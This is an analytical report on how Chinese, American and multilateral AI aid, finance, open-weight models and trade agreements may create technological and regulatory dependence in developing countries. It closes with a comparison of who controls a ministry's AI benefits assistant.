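So far there seems to be only one direct statistical test of whether Chinese finance for AI leads to more digital business. It covers ten Southeast Asian countries and uses the AI exports database to identify those that had received a Chinese AI project by 2017. It then counts the Digital Silk Road projects that each country planned, carried out or completed in each year from 2018 to 2020. If early projects created dependence, the countries that had them should have signed more deals later.

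After allowing for income, economic freedom, phone subscriptions and internet use, countries with earlier AI projects had 0.62 more digital projects a year than the others. The standard error was 0.46, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.46 = −0.28 to 1.52

Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The author concludes that economic freedom mattered more than earlier AI imports.

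The interval is wide compared with the number of projects. Only three countries, Cambodia, Indonesia and Laos, had received AI projects, and between them they averaged 2.3 digital projects a year. An effect of 1.2 projects a year is well inside the interval and would mean that earlier AI projects had doubled that number. The test therefore cannot rule out a large effect. At most, it makes an increase of two or more projects a year unlikely.

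Even that depends on trusting the model. The 29 observations come from ten countries followed for up to three years, so they contain much less information than 29 separate countries would. Anything else that set Cambodia, Indonesia and Laos apart could also be mistaken for an effect of AI projects. Those three countries had fewer digital projects on a simple average than the other seven, which averaged 3.8 a year, and the estimate became positive only after the adjustments. A second version of the test, using the previous year's economic conditions, gave −1.40 with a standard error of 1.99. Its interval, from about −5.3 to 2.5, includes almost any plausible effect.

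The outcome is also a poor measure of dependence. After earlier projects that included a Huawei "Safe City" site in Bandung and a maritime surveillance system, Indonesia had 13 digital projects with China in the three years. That total does not show whether Indonesia could have replaced the Chinese suppliers.

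## What AI programmes supply and which models recipients use

The telecom engineers Huawei trained in Kenya and Nigeria could find work with its rivals, but their countries still relied on foreign companies to design the equipment. The AI programmes offered in late 2026 range from six-day workshops to data centres costing billions of dollars. They differ just as widely in what a country can still do after the provider stops paying.

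### China's courses, centres and weather warnings

China announced its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in September 2024. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, it covers infrastructure, industry, training, data and security governance, and lists ten actions. Training is the easiest part to measure. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years. If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, each would get

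5,000 ÷ (134 × 5) ≈ 7.5

places a year. The yearly total for all developing countries together is about what Huawei's Nairobi centre alone trained in 2017, by the company's estimate.

The courses can also be very short. In September 2026, representatives of 37 countries attended a six-day workshop at Peking University, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). It was the Chinese foreign ministry's fourth such workshop. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that assistant foreign minister Liu Bin told participants that capacity building should not be a one-way gift and should give countries the underlying ability to develop on their own.

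China will also set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. In July 2026 China gave Djibouti a second version of the system, according to Qianlong (2026), a Beijing news site. If Djibouti runs MAZU on its own machines, it can keep issuing warnings without Chinese help until the software needs an update, but China can end the service if the forecasts come from servers in China.

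China released a progress report on the action plan in October 2026 at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Hu's *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026) reports that the forum drew nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and organisations. Asked about the progress report, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that every country has the right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes him but gives no figures for money spent or people trained. The number of training places and workshops would not show whether China is meeting Guo's standard. It would be more useful to know how many trainees were still teaching or building AI systems two years later, and whose machines they were using.

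The newest part of the Chinese effort is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is not yet clear what WAICO will supply, and it may affect members' AI rules more than their equipment. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese state website, concedes that implementation, data standards and security protocols will take patient diplomacy, and praises China for "weaving a web of mutual dependence".

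### The lecturer from Gondar

A programme for African lecturers is a better guide than the official totals to what a country might keep. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, runs it with Peking University and a scientific council of the African Union. The first group, from ten African countries, went to Beijing in April 2026. They studied processor architecture, compiler optimisation (making programs run efficiently on a given chip) and distributed training (splitting the training of one model across many machines). They practised on FlagOS, BAAI's free software for running AI on chips from different makers.

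One of them, the Ethiopian academic Kedir Yassin Hussen, returned to the University of Gondar and in May spent six days teaching the material to colleagues and students. China Economic Net's *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026) describes this, relying on FlagOS for its account of the classes. The outlet is state-run, but the article's questions about what happens next are sensible.

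If BAAI ended the programme, Kedir would keep his knowledge and his curriculum, and the university could go on using the software because it is open source. But his classes ran on computing resources that FlagOS provided, and those could disappear. Kedir's paper on running AI in older data centres, which won a workshop award, suggests one remedy. BAAI says it wants to bring idle or underused hardware under common software for teaching and research, which would let universities use machines they already have.

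AI laboratories need staff as well as computers. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who leads an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University, said his students had started on laptops and a free Google service. When the laboratory provided its own servers, demand rose quickly, and it needed staff and procedures to share out the computing time. He also said researchers spent more time on experiments than on turning the results into services for other people.

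The course went deeper than Huawei's and also taught software that works with several makers' chips, which should make it easier to change supplier. The African council's vice-chair said some teachers from the first group had already begun passing on what they learned. A few months is too short to tell whether the teaching will last. No Nigerian university took part, although Nigeria wants Chinese help with AI. When China Economic Net asked a Nigerian official how much of the computing capacity in the national AI strategy existed, he talked about skills programmes and gave no figure.

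### American exports and a stalled data centre

Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, companies supply much more expensive goods. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security software, and the government offers the ones it selects finance, faster export licences and diplomatic support.

The programme has no large budget of its own. IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that advised the Commerce Department on the programme, expects the money to come from DFC and the US Export-Import Bank. Together they can commit about $305 billion over six years, but that has to cover every sector. It comes to

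$305 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $51 billion a year

which is about 8 per cent of the $650 billion that analysts expect the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The export bank's leaders have also indicated that they may put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and minerals. When IFP published its advice, the government was months late in inviting proposals.

What a recipient would keep depends on whether it buys machines or rents them. IFP urged the US government to favour cloud services run by American companies, especially in countries that are not close allies. A cloud customer keeps paying, which ties the supplier's success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", and a Chinese rival would have to match the platform and applications as well as the chips. The operator can also revoke access, while a chip seller loses control once the chips cross the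 border. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise advised Washington to put the cloud and models first in countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya.

These recommendations are not government policy, but they are unusually direct evidence that some advisers see dependence as an advantage. IFP also recognises that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria want to avoid dependence. For these countries it suggests domestic data centres and confidential computing, which protects data even during processing. These measures would help with privacy, but an American operator could still switch the service off.

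Most of the American money will come from companies. *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, an opinion article by Ratna, puts Microsoft's commitment to AI infrastructure in developing countries at about $50 billion by the end of the decade. Microsoft and G42, an AI firm from Abu Dhabi, also planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya. That project has reportedly stalled, and IFP cites it as a warning against building more capacity than customers will use.

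If a private data centre in Kenya is never finished, the government has no loan to repay, but the country doesn't get the computing power. A government can still lose money on a private project if it has promised to buy computing time, guaranteed the electricity supply or waived taxes. Analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's described the fiscal exposure from debt-funded AI projects as "indirect but potentially material", according to Fortune (2026).

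### Money from international bodies

International bodies have much less to spend than companies such as Microsoft. *Financing the AI Triad*, a University of Oxford white paper (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), lists the main commitments. Current AI, a partnership launched in Paris in 2025 by governments, foundations and companies, began with $400 million for public datasets and open-source tools. Microsoft plans to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesia alone. The paper also gives $14.7 billion for Microsoft's investment in Brazil, but the company announced that sum in reais, so it is closer to $2.7 billion. African leaders have proposed a $60 billion fund, and the UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund for AI, a platform to coordinate funders, and a system for matching gifts of equipment or services with countries that need them.

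The UN has made more progress with institutions that cost little. In July 2026 it launched a global network of AI capacity-building centres in Geneva (Xinhua, *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network*, 2026). The World Bank mainly offers loans and advice. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI and adapt it to their needs, and only then try to advance the technology.

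### How AI programmes differ from infrastructure loans

The table compares an ordinary infrastructure loan with the main things that AI programmes supply. The entries describe typical cases.

| | Infrastructure loan | Training course | Downloaded open-weight model | Cloud service or closed model | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of millions to billions of dollars | About $1,200 a person per week, at Kenyan telecom prices | Free | Small at first, then grows with use | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars |
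| Share of cost that recurs | Small for a dam, larger for a phone network | All of it, if teaching is to continue | Nothing for the model, most of the cost of running it | Nearly all | Large, because chips need replacing |
| Life of the asset | Decades for a dam, several years for phone equipment | Years, if graduates use the skills | Indefinite, though newer models overtake it | The length of the contract | Decades for the building, a few years for the chips |
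| Ease of replacing it | Hard in mid-life, easier when equipment is due for renewal | Easy | Easy, apart from testing | Depends on the cost of moving data and programs | Hard, because few firms make advanced chips |
| Repayment | By the government, over a decade or two | None | None, though running costs continue | None, but bills continue | By the owner, or by the government if it borrowed |
| Who can cut off service | The maker, by withholding parts and software | The provider, by cancelling future courses | Nobody, once the user has a copy | The operator or its government, immediately | Whoever operates it, or a government that blocks new chips |

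The biggest difference between borrowing for a dam and using AI is when the government pays. For a dam, it makes one large decision and then spends years repaying the loan, whereas for AI it makes a small decision and then pays every month. Debt statistics would capture the dam loan but could miss nearly all of the spending on AI.

A data centre that the government buys with a long loan combines the drawbacks of both. Suppose a government borrows $20 million for AI computers on terms like those of the cheap China Exim loans in Hubbard's sample, with 11 equal repayments in years five to fifteen. If the computers are out of date after five years, the government will have repaid

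$20 million ÷ 11 ≈ $1.8 million

and will still owe about $18.2 million when it needs to buy new ones. A phone network has a milder version of this problem, and a railway hardly has it at all.

### Downloads, use and official adoption

To find out how far countries already depend on a provider, researchers would need to know which models people there use. Download figures are easy to get but are the weakest evidence. By July 2026 users had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to a Chinese-language article by Xinhua (2026). That is more than one download for every person alive, so the total cannot be a count of separate users. A developer may download ten models to test them and keep one, and automated systems download the same file repeatedly. The total also includes downloads in rich countries. The article's main example of a satisfied user is Airbnb,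 an American company that runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen model.

The evidence on use is more relevant but less precise. In *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, Ninsiima (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are increasingly popular with African developers, especially in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria. Modifying an existing model is cheaper for these developers than training one, because they are short of computing power and data. But their preference for these models does not show how many citizens or companies use what they build.

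Developers in poorer countries also use models from outside China. Teams building models for local languages often start from open models by Meta, Google, Alibaba or Mistral and train them further on local data, according to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development. Latin American institutions have gone further with LatAm-GPT, for which more than 30 partners have pooled over eight terabytes of text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The institutions keep control of their own data and license it for agreed uses.

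Official adoption matters most for dependence, because a ministry finds it harder to change models than a programmer does, and its choice affects everyone who needs its services. It is also the least documented. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of which models governments in developing countries use. Chia and Ohlenburg (2026), in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, estimate that governments in low- and middle-income countries buy about $5.4 trillion of goods and services a year, and that AI is a small share of this. Even 1 per cent would be

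0.01 × $5.4 trillion = $54 billion

a year, more than Microsoft plans to invest in developing countries by 2030. If governments become dependent on AI suppliers, it may happen mainly through ordinary purchases from their own budgets and not through aid.

### Whose chips and clouds

American companies have a much clearer lead in hardware than Chinese companies have in open models. According to IFP, as of 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States and ran more than a quarter of those centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found that Chinese companies had a role in only 0.3 per cent of the AI projects by value. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, an article in a student-run policy journal, puts five cloud companies' share of the world's AI computing power at more than 80 per cent. That figure needs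 a better source, but it is consistent with the others.

A government that owns a supercomputer can still depend on foreign firms for its parts. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, describe Brazil's Santos Dumont supercomputer, which the government owns through a research institute. Brazil decides who may use the machine, which matters a great deal to its researchers, but the chips and technical support come from companies that include Nvidia, and Brazil has to keep finding money for maintenance and upgrades.

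### Do open-weight models free the recipient?

Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computing researcher, argues for open-weight models in China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026). He says African teams can run them on local machines, protect sensitive data and train them for local needs, which reduces dependence on any foreign company. He is right that they reduce dependence compared with closed models, since nobody can revoke a downloaded copy.

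The difficulty is that a model does nothing without a machine to run it. Suppose a ministry buys computers for $4 million that last five years, and spends $0.7 million a year on electricity and staff. The free model then costs

4 ÷ 5 + 0.7 = $1.5 million a year

If a closed model would do the same work for $1.2 million a year, the ministry is paying an extra $0.3 million for control over its data and protection from being cut off. That may well be worth the money for tax records but not for translating tourist leaflets. These figures are invented, but a finance ministry could do the same calculation with real prices.

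A ministry without suitable machines can run an open model on a foreign cloud, but it then depends on the cloud company. China Daily's example of a local success is a Kenyan app that helps people manage their blood sugar. The app uses a product from the Chinese firm DeepWisdom, but the article does not report where the model runs. The app is therefore evidence that Chinese AI is useful in Kenya, but not that the app's makers are independent.

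The downloaded copy also becomes outdated, and if its maker stops publishing new versions, the user has to keep an older model or move to another family. Nderu recommends treating open models as scaffolding for training researchers and building African datasets, and warns that institutions should check open-source tools for data protection risks before adopting them.

Open-weight models reduce dependence on the model's maker if the user can run them, but they do much less to reduce dependence on chips and electricity. The countries that would gain most from this independence are often the least able to afford the hardware.

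### Do open-weight models bring the provider's hardware with them?

Critics of China's open models worry that the free models are bait, and that countries that build their services on Qwen or DeepSeek will eventually need Chinese chips and cloud computing to run them.

The evidence so far is mostly against this. *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (The Week, 2026) reports that Gulf governments combine American chips for the most advanced AI with Chinese open models that run on infrastructure they already have. The article is an analysis that does not count systems, and Gulf states are far richer than most recipients. But market figures also show that Chinese firms are almost absent from AI data centres outside the United States, so most Chinese models in use abroad are probably running on other companies' machines. These figures are not conclusive, because they would not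 include a small server in an office.

The training at Gondar is also evidence against the claim. If BAAI had wanted to tie lecturers to Chinese chips, it would have had little reason to teach them software that works on chips from different makers.

Packaged systems are a more plausible route to Chinese hardware. Chinese firms sell "AI-in-a-box" products which, according to DFRLab, are designed for places with little computing power. A district hospital that buys one gets the model and the machine together, and may have no staff who can separate them. In that case, buying the box creates the commitment, and would do so even if the model inside were American.

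The claim could become true later if new Chinese models ran much faster or more cheaply on Chinese chips, which would give users a reason to change hardware. Researchers could check by running the same open model on several makers' chips each year and publishing the cost per answer. For now, Chinese open models may even help American chip makers by giving their customers more models to run.

### Where the lending record applies

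Past lending is a good guide to some layers of AI and a poor guide to others. Bundling could still link the layers, since in theory supplying one helps sell the next, but the evidence differs for each layer.

The telecom record applies well to AI skills training. It suggests that short courses will not create a local industry, and that they will not tie a country to a supplier unless employers come to expect one company's certificates, as happened with Cisco.

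Lending records are of little use for understanding downloaded models. A loan leaves a debt, and a phone network needs parts from its maker, but a downloaded model creates no debt and doesn't need its maker for repairs. A closed model on the provider's servers is more like a service contract. The statistical studies don't help with either kind of model, since a free download involves no money and the studies measure the effect of money.

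Cloud services most closely resemble the contracts under which equipment makers ran African phone networks. A cloud operator could recommend its own models, much as Huawei recommended its own equipment. But the phone company still had its masts when such a contract ended, whereas a cloud customer keeps only its data, provided it can export them.

Ethiopia's dispute with ZTE is a misleading guide to AI dependency in one respect. Most of the cost of replacing ZTE came from losing its cheap credit. A ministry that rents computing power has not borrowed to buy it, so losing credit should add little to the cost of switching suppliers. Moving records and rewriting programs should cost much more. A cheaper loan from a rival government would therefore do less to help the ministry switch than it would have done for Ethiopia.

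When a government borrows to build a data centre, the findings about loan contracts apply directly. The telecom record is a worse guide to what happens when the supplier causes trouble. Ethiopia could turn to Ericsson, but a country that loses access to the most advanced chips may have no comparable supplier.

Governments already control this trade. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018. China has restricted exports of rare earths, which chip makers need, although it suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026. The World Bank calls such layers potential "choke points". Lenders have seldom been able to cut off something a borrower had already received, so the lending databases contain almost no evidence on how countries cope with this kind of pressure.

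Cheap electricity is unlikely to give a country a large advantage in selling AI computing. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the cost of AI computing in 85 countries and found that it varies by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware is the largest cost and has a world price. Small differences in regulation, finance or customers' trust can outweigh that advantage. A country that borrows to build data centres and plans to repay by selling computing time abroad is therefore taking a considerable risk.

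### What poorer countries can afford

In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that governments should not try to own everything to avoid dependence, as they sometimes conclude they should. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full budget cost of their AI industrial policies poorly. He recommends that they adopt existing AI, govern better and make it easier for businesses to use the technology.

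Switching-cost theory partly supports him. The ministry in the earlier example would spend $12 million to leave its cloud supplier, so the supplier can overcharge it by $12 million at most. If a national cloud would cost the ministry $50 million more than renting, preventing the overcharge would not justify the expense. The government would also have to value protection against a cut-off, or some other benefit, at $38 million or more. A defence ministry might reasonably value it that highly, but an agency that publishes crop prices probably should not.

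Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* cites a count of 103 capabilities across six layers of AI, more than any treasury could fund in full. It suggests that governments decide what to build at home, what to share with neighbours and what to buy on terms that let them leave. Such terms would cost less to include before signing a contract than to add afterwards.

In another report, the World Bank also warns that advanced economies could pull further ahead and that slow adopters of AI could lose export opportunities.

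Velasco and colleagues propose a way to finance AI that would reduce the power of any one provider. They studied nine international funds, including Gavi, which pays for vaccines, and the Green Climate Fund. Their main rules for an AI fund are:

- No contributor should have more than 20 per cent of the votes, and independent experts should review proposals.
- Donors should renew the fund every three to five years, and it should hold enough cash for 12 months of payments.
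- Each country should write its own investment plan, covering data, algorithms and computing power.
- The fund should use a few clear measures of progress and change them if they stop being useful.
- It should publish its finances as it spends, with random audits and protection for whistleblowers.

The voting limit addresses the most important problem in the lending record, because it would stop a single funder from threatening to withdraw money over an unrelated dispute. Most AI costs recur, so predictable funding would suit AI better than a one-off loan. But the proposal would begin with about 12 months of funding and release more as results came in. This protects donors against waste, though it would be awkward for a university that has to employ people to maintain its servers.

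The paper also suggests different finance for different stages. Governments would lay the foundations, including national data centres, with public loans and grants for technical help. Funding tied to results would pay for improvements, and private investors would come in once the systems were mature. Loans make sense for a data centre's buildings and power supply. A loan for the chips should be no longer than their useful life, or the government will be repaying $18 million on obsolete machines. The paper leaves training largely outside its scope, although the laboratory in Addis Ababa was short of staff.

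Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is untested and that no published research compares ways of financing AI in poor countries. Health and climate funds are also an imperfect model for financing AI, because AI systems, unlike vaccines, need regular upgrades.

India deals with ageing chips in another way. Private companies own and run about 18,000 AI processors, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers, as Sharma and Munga describe. The subsidy covers up to 40 per cent of the cost, or all of it for firms building general-purpose models, and in return the government takes a stake of about 2 to 4 per cent in the firms that benefit. If the chips become obsolete, the companies bear much of the loss, and the government can change suppliers at the next tender. But India has a big budget, many engineers and enough demand to bargain with, which most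 recipients of AI aid lack.

Smaller countries could share computing centres, as South Africa's public centre already serves researchers in neighbouring countries. But developing countries have a mixed record of helping one another with technology. Brazilian farming methods sometimes damaged soils in Africa until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. An Indian project that linked African universities and hospitals to Indian ones had delays and confusion over who was responsible for what. Sharma and Munga conclude that such cooperation works only if the recipient has enough skill to adapt what it receives.

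Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, points to India, the Gulf states and China as sources of new choices for developing countries. A government that has signed with one supplier will keep those choices only if that supplier has to hand over the data in a form that a rival can read.

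## How dependence could affect AI regulation and oversight

A government that accepts foreign help with AI still has to decide what safety rules to write, whose models to use, and how to check those models once officials rely on them. Nobody has measured how such help affects any of these decisions. Each decision has a rough counterpart in the infrastructure finance record, and recent laws and trade agreements give some idea of how well the comparison holds.

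### Where recipients' AI laws come from

The closest counterpart to AI regulation in infrastructure finance is economic reform. Lenders' conditions mostly failed to get governments to reform, and Chinese money seems to have slowed reform without spreading Chinese rules. If AI follows the same pattern, countries that take Chinese help will probably write their own AI laws or borrow them from elsewhere.

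DFRLab lists Vietnam among the states whose positions on AI governance align with China's, but Vietnam's first AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, took many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law* calls the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe.

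The EU Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans those in the highest and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. Vietnam's law has three levels and deals with banned practices separately, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains. Under Vietnam's law, a system is medium-risk if, for example, users might not realise they are talking to an AI. The level determines whether a company has to notify the authorities or have its system assessed. The law is also shorter, with 35 articles to the EU's 113. One chapter covers infrastructure and national AI sovereignty, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025).

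China's rules concentrate on generative AI services, safety assessments and the labelling of AI-made content, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Vietnam also forbids companies to erase required labels (Viet Law, *Vietnam Launches First AI Law*). But the EU requires labels on some AI content too, so this overlap doesn't show whether Vietnam's rule came from China. Better evidence would be Vietnam adopting a duty otherwise found only in Chinese law, such as the requirement that generative AI uphold "core socialist values".

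The most likely explanation for the match with Europe is that Vietnam copied the EU Act. The Act was public and finished, and Vietnam was in a hurry, since it drafted the new law less than three months after passing a looser framework. Advice from European officials could also have played a part, but there is no sign of pressure.

Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, seems to have two sources. It was based partly on the EU AI Act, according to Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan “On Artificial Intelligence”*. Like the EU Act, it sets risk levels and bans manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring (ranking citizens by their behaviour), though it allows a legal exception for social scoring. But Chambers' *Overview of Kazakhstani Draft Laws on AI* traces most of the draft's 28 articles to an existing Kazakh law on information systems.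 Kazakhstan joined WAICO, China's new AI organisation, six months after the law took effect, so membership can't have shaped it.

The African bills look less like EU law. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines a Nigerian bill that lists ethical principles, requires risk assessments and sets penalties, but has no risk levels. A Kenyan bill would set up a professional society for AI and robotics and license the technologies. The African Union's strategy has its own four kinds of risk: environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment), and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji compared these texts with the EU Act and the OECD's AI principles but not with Chinese rules, so their comparison can't rule out Chinese influence.

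None of this suggests that a provider of AI help has been able to dictate a recipient's law. The evidence is thin, because it covers four countries and comes partly from law firms, which have a commercial interest in pointing out duties familiar from European law. A country can also copy a law without being able to enforce it. Okolo and Raji report that critics worry EU-style rules may not suit countries with different economies and weaker regulators.

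### American trade agreements and partners' digital rules

The United States has asked for influence over digital rules much more openly than China has. Since October 2025 it has signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with ten partners, most of them developing countries. *The New Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the U.S. and Jordan* (Malkawi, 2026) describes these as short, asymmetric deals that use access to the American market and the threat of new tariffs to obtain commitments. They resemble the World Bank's conditional lending, except that partners accept the conditions in return for lower tariffs instead of a loan.

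All ten agreements contain a promise not to discriminate against American digital services or products, according to CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from a technology industry association. It is unclear whether an AI safety law would break that promise. For example, a country might require safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule would treat all companies alike, but if only American companies sell such models there, it would affect only them.

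The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) forbids digital taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact", which includes taxes that are neutral on paper but unequal in effect. Its clause on digital services omits those words. Malaysia could argue that the omission was deliberate and that a neutrally worded safety test for AI models is therefore legal. The United States could reply that the clause has no exception for neutral rules. Malaysia would be on safer legal ground if the test's threshold also covered Chinese models.

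The agreements also bar partners from demanding source code from American companies as a condition of doing business, so a government could not make every AI company hand over its code before launch. A regulator can still require code for a specific investigation or inspection, such as one that follows a complaint. Regulators could probably also send test questions to a model, since that requires no code. Most partners must accept American physical goods that meet American or international standards without assessing them again, which could cover a medical scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot.

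Another set of clauses concerns digital trade agreements with other countries. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) covers the nine texts available in March, before Jordan signed.

| Partner | What happens if it wants a digital trade agreement with another country |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Cambodia | It must first consult the United States if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" |
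| Indonesia | It must first "communicate with" the United States in the same circumstances |
| Bangladesh | If the other country jeopardizes those interests and consultations fail, the United States may end the deal and restore its tariffs |
| Guatemala | The United States may do the same if the agreement is with "certain countries" |
| Taiwan | The United States may do the same if the agreement is with a "covered nation", a legal term that includes China |
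| Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador | The text has no such clause |

Several partners also promised to drop existing rules. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American cloud providers and social media platforms to pay 6 per cent of their local revenue into a domestic fund. Indonesia agreed to exempt American companies from local content requirements. Bangladesh agreed to remove a rule that required online services to give their encryption keys to the authorities. Removing that rule would protect Bangladeshi users as well as American companies, so outside pressure on a government can benefit its citizens.

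*The New Containment Doctrine*, by the American think tank CSIS, argues that the clauses in US trade agreements are meant to stop other countries from copying the EU's rules for large online platforms. It found that small economies accepted the clauses in return for lower tariffs, while Brazil kept its platform bill despite an American trade investigation. None of the agreements had taken effect when CSIS wrote, so although they are strong evidence of US aims, they are weak evidence that the United States can achieve them.

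Malaysia's agreement is the most revealing case because American leverage suddenly shrank. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the deal rested. Malaysia had never ratified the deal, and in March its new trade minister declared it "null and void", according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reports that neither government had given formal notice by 19 March, so the deal's legal status remained unclear. Still, the minister's reaction fits the theory of aid as payment for policy, which predicts that a concession loses its appeal once the reward is gone.

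ANU's *Southeast Asia confronts new and uncertain geoeconomic era* treats the agreement as superseded, but the wider campaign continues. CSIS points out that Washington can still threaten tariffs under other laws, and Jordan signed its agreement five months after the ruling.

### Declarations on AI safety

International declarations on AI safety commit governments to very little, but they are a convenient way to check whether recipients follow a patron. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The United States signed the Seoul ministerial statement in May 2024, but China did not. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States refused.

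Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed all three. The United States did not sign in Paris and China did not sign in Seoul, so these four governments did not always follow either country. That is only mild evidence against policy dependence on either, since signing requires as little of a government as a General Assembly vote. Indonesia later signed both an American trade agreement and the founding agreement of WAICO, which suggests it sees little conflict between the two.

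### Rules about whose models to buy

Telecom purchases are the best guide to how governments will choose AI models. Ethiopia replaced ZTE in most of its zones once Ericsson was ready to take over, and Kenya's private operators bought from several makers. These cases are moderately good evidence that buyers can change suppliers if they have a rival offer and the money to accept it. It is less certain that this applies to AI, because a model is easier to replace than a phone network but the cloud it runs on may be harder to replace.

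Some rules require the use of a particular country's products, as tied Chinese loans do. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* counted more than 750 Chinese-financed digital projects, worth over $70 billion in total, in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021. A loan for a data centre could carry the same requirement, but a free model download cannot.

Other rules restrict which suppliers a country can use. If Malaysia's agreement with the United States took effect, Malaysia would cooperate in restricting its citizens' and companies' dealings with firms on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist that includes Huawei. Its state-owned companies would have to buy on commercial grounds and could not discriminate against American services. A state power company could still choose a Chinese AI model because it was cheaper, but not to win favor with the Chinese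 government. Malaysia's trade ministry has denied that a separate article would oblige the country to follow American sanctions.

In a February 2026 joint statement, North Macedonia and the United States agreed to limit the benefits of procurement commitments to countries that have made the same commitments, according to the trade site Djaghe. That could exclude Chinese bidders without naming China. Taiwan, which is not an aid recipient, went further and promised to bar certain purchases from countries outside its procurement and trade agreements.

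A ministry that wants to avoid dependence might accept only bids that use open-weight models, so that it could keep a copy if the supplier left. An American company that sells closed models could object that the ministry was demanding its technology as a condition of doing business. The texts quoted in CCIA's summary exempt government purchases from the clause against such demands in only five of ten cases (Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia), although the summary implies that most of the agreements do. In Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Jordan, the government would have to make the reasonable but untested argument that a company that loses one contract can still do business in the country.

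There is little evidence of governments outside the Gulf states using several AI suppliers at once. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Africa, Huawei has planned to spend $430 million on data centres, Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa, and Microsoft is expanding with the Abu Dhabi firm G42. The presence of these suppliers does not show that a given ministry could switch between them.

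Ministries can now download AI models from several countries, which weakens the Atlantic Council's argument that many countries have few alternatives to Chinese AI services.

### Who controls a benefits assistant

Suppose a social affairs ministry wants an AI assistant that tells citizens which benefits they can claim. The ministry could use a company's closed model on that company's servers, put an open-weight model in the company's cloud, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The table shows who would control what in each case, unless the contract changed this.

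| | Provider's hosted model | Open weights in the provider's cloud | Open weights on the ministry's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the logs | The provider, and the ministry if it keeps its own copy | The ministry, and possibly the cloud operator | The ministry and any contractors it lets in |
| Who can change the version | The provider | The ministry, if it installed its own copy | The ministry |
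| Who can test it | The ministry can send it questions; only the provider can examine its parameters | The ministry and any laboratory it chooses | The ministry and any laboratory it chooses |
| Who can switch it off | The ministry, the provider or the provider's government | The ministry, the cloud operator or the operator's government | The ministry |

The logs matter when a citizen complains. If the assistant wrongly told a widow that she had no right to a pension, an investigator would need the exact question, the answer and the model version. A ministry that uses a hosted model can record the question and answer itself as they pass through its website, but it may be unable to repeat the conversation because the provider has retired that version.

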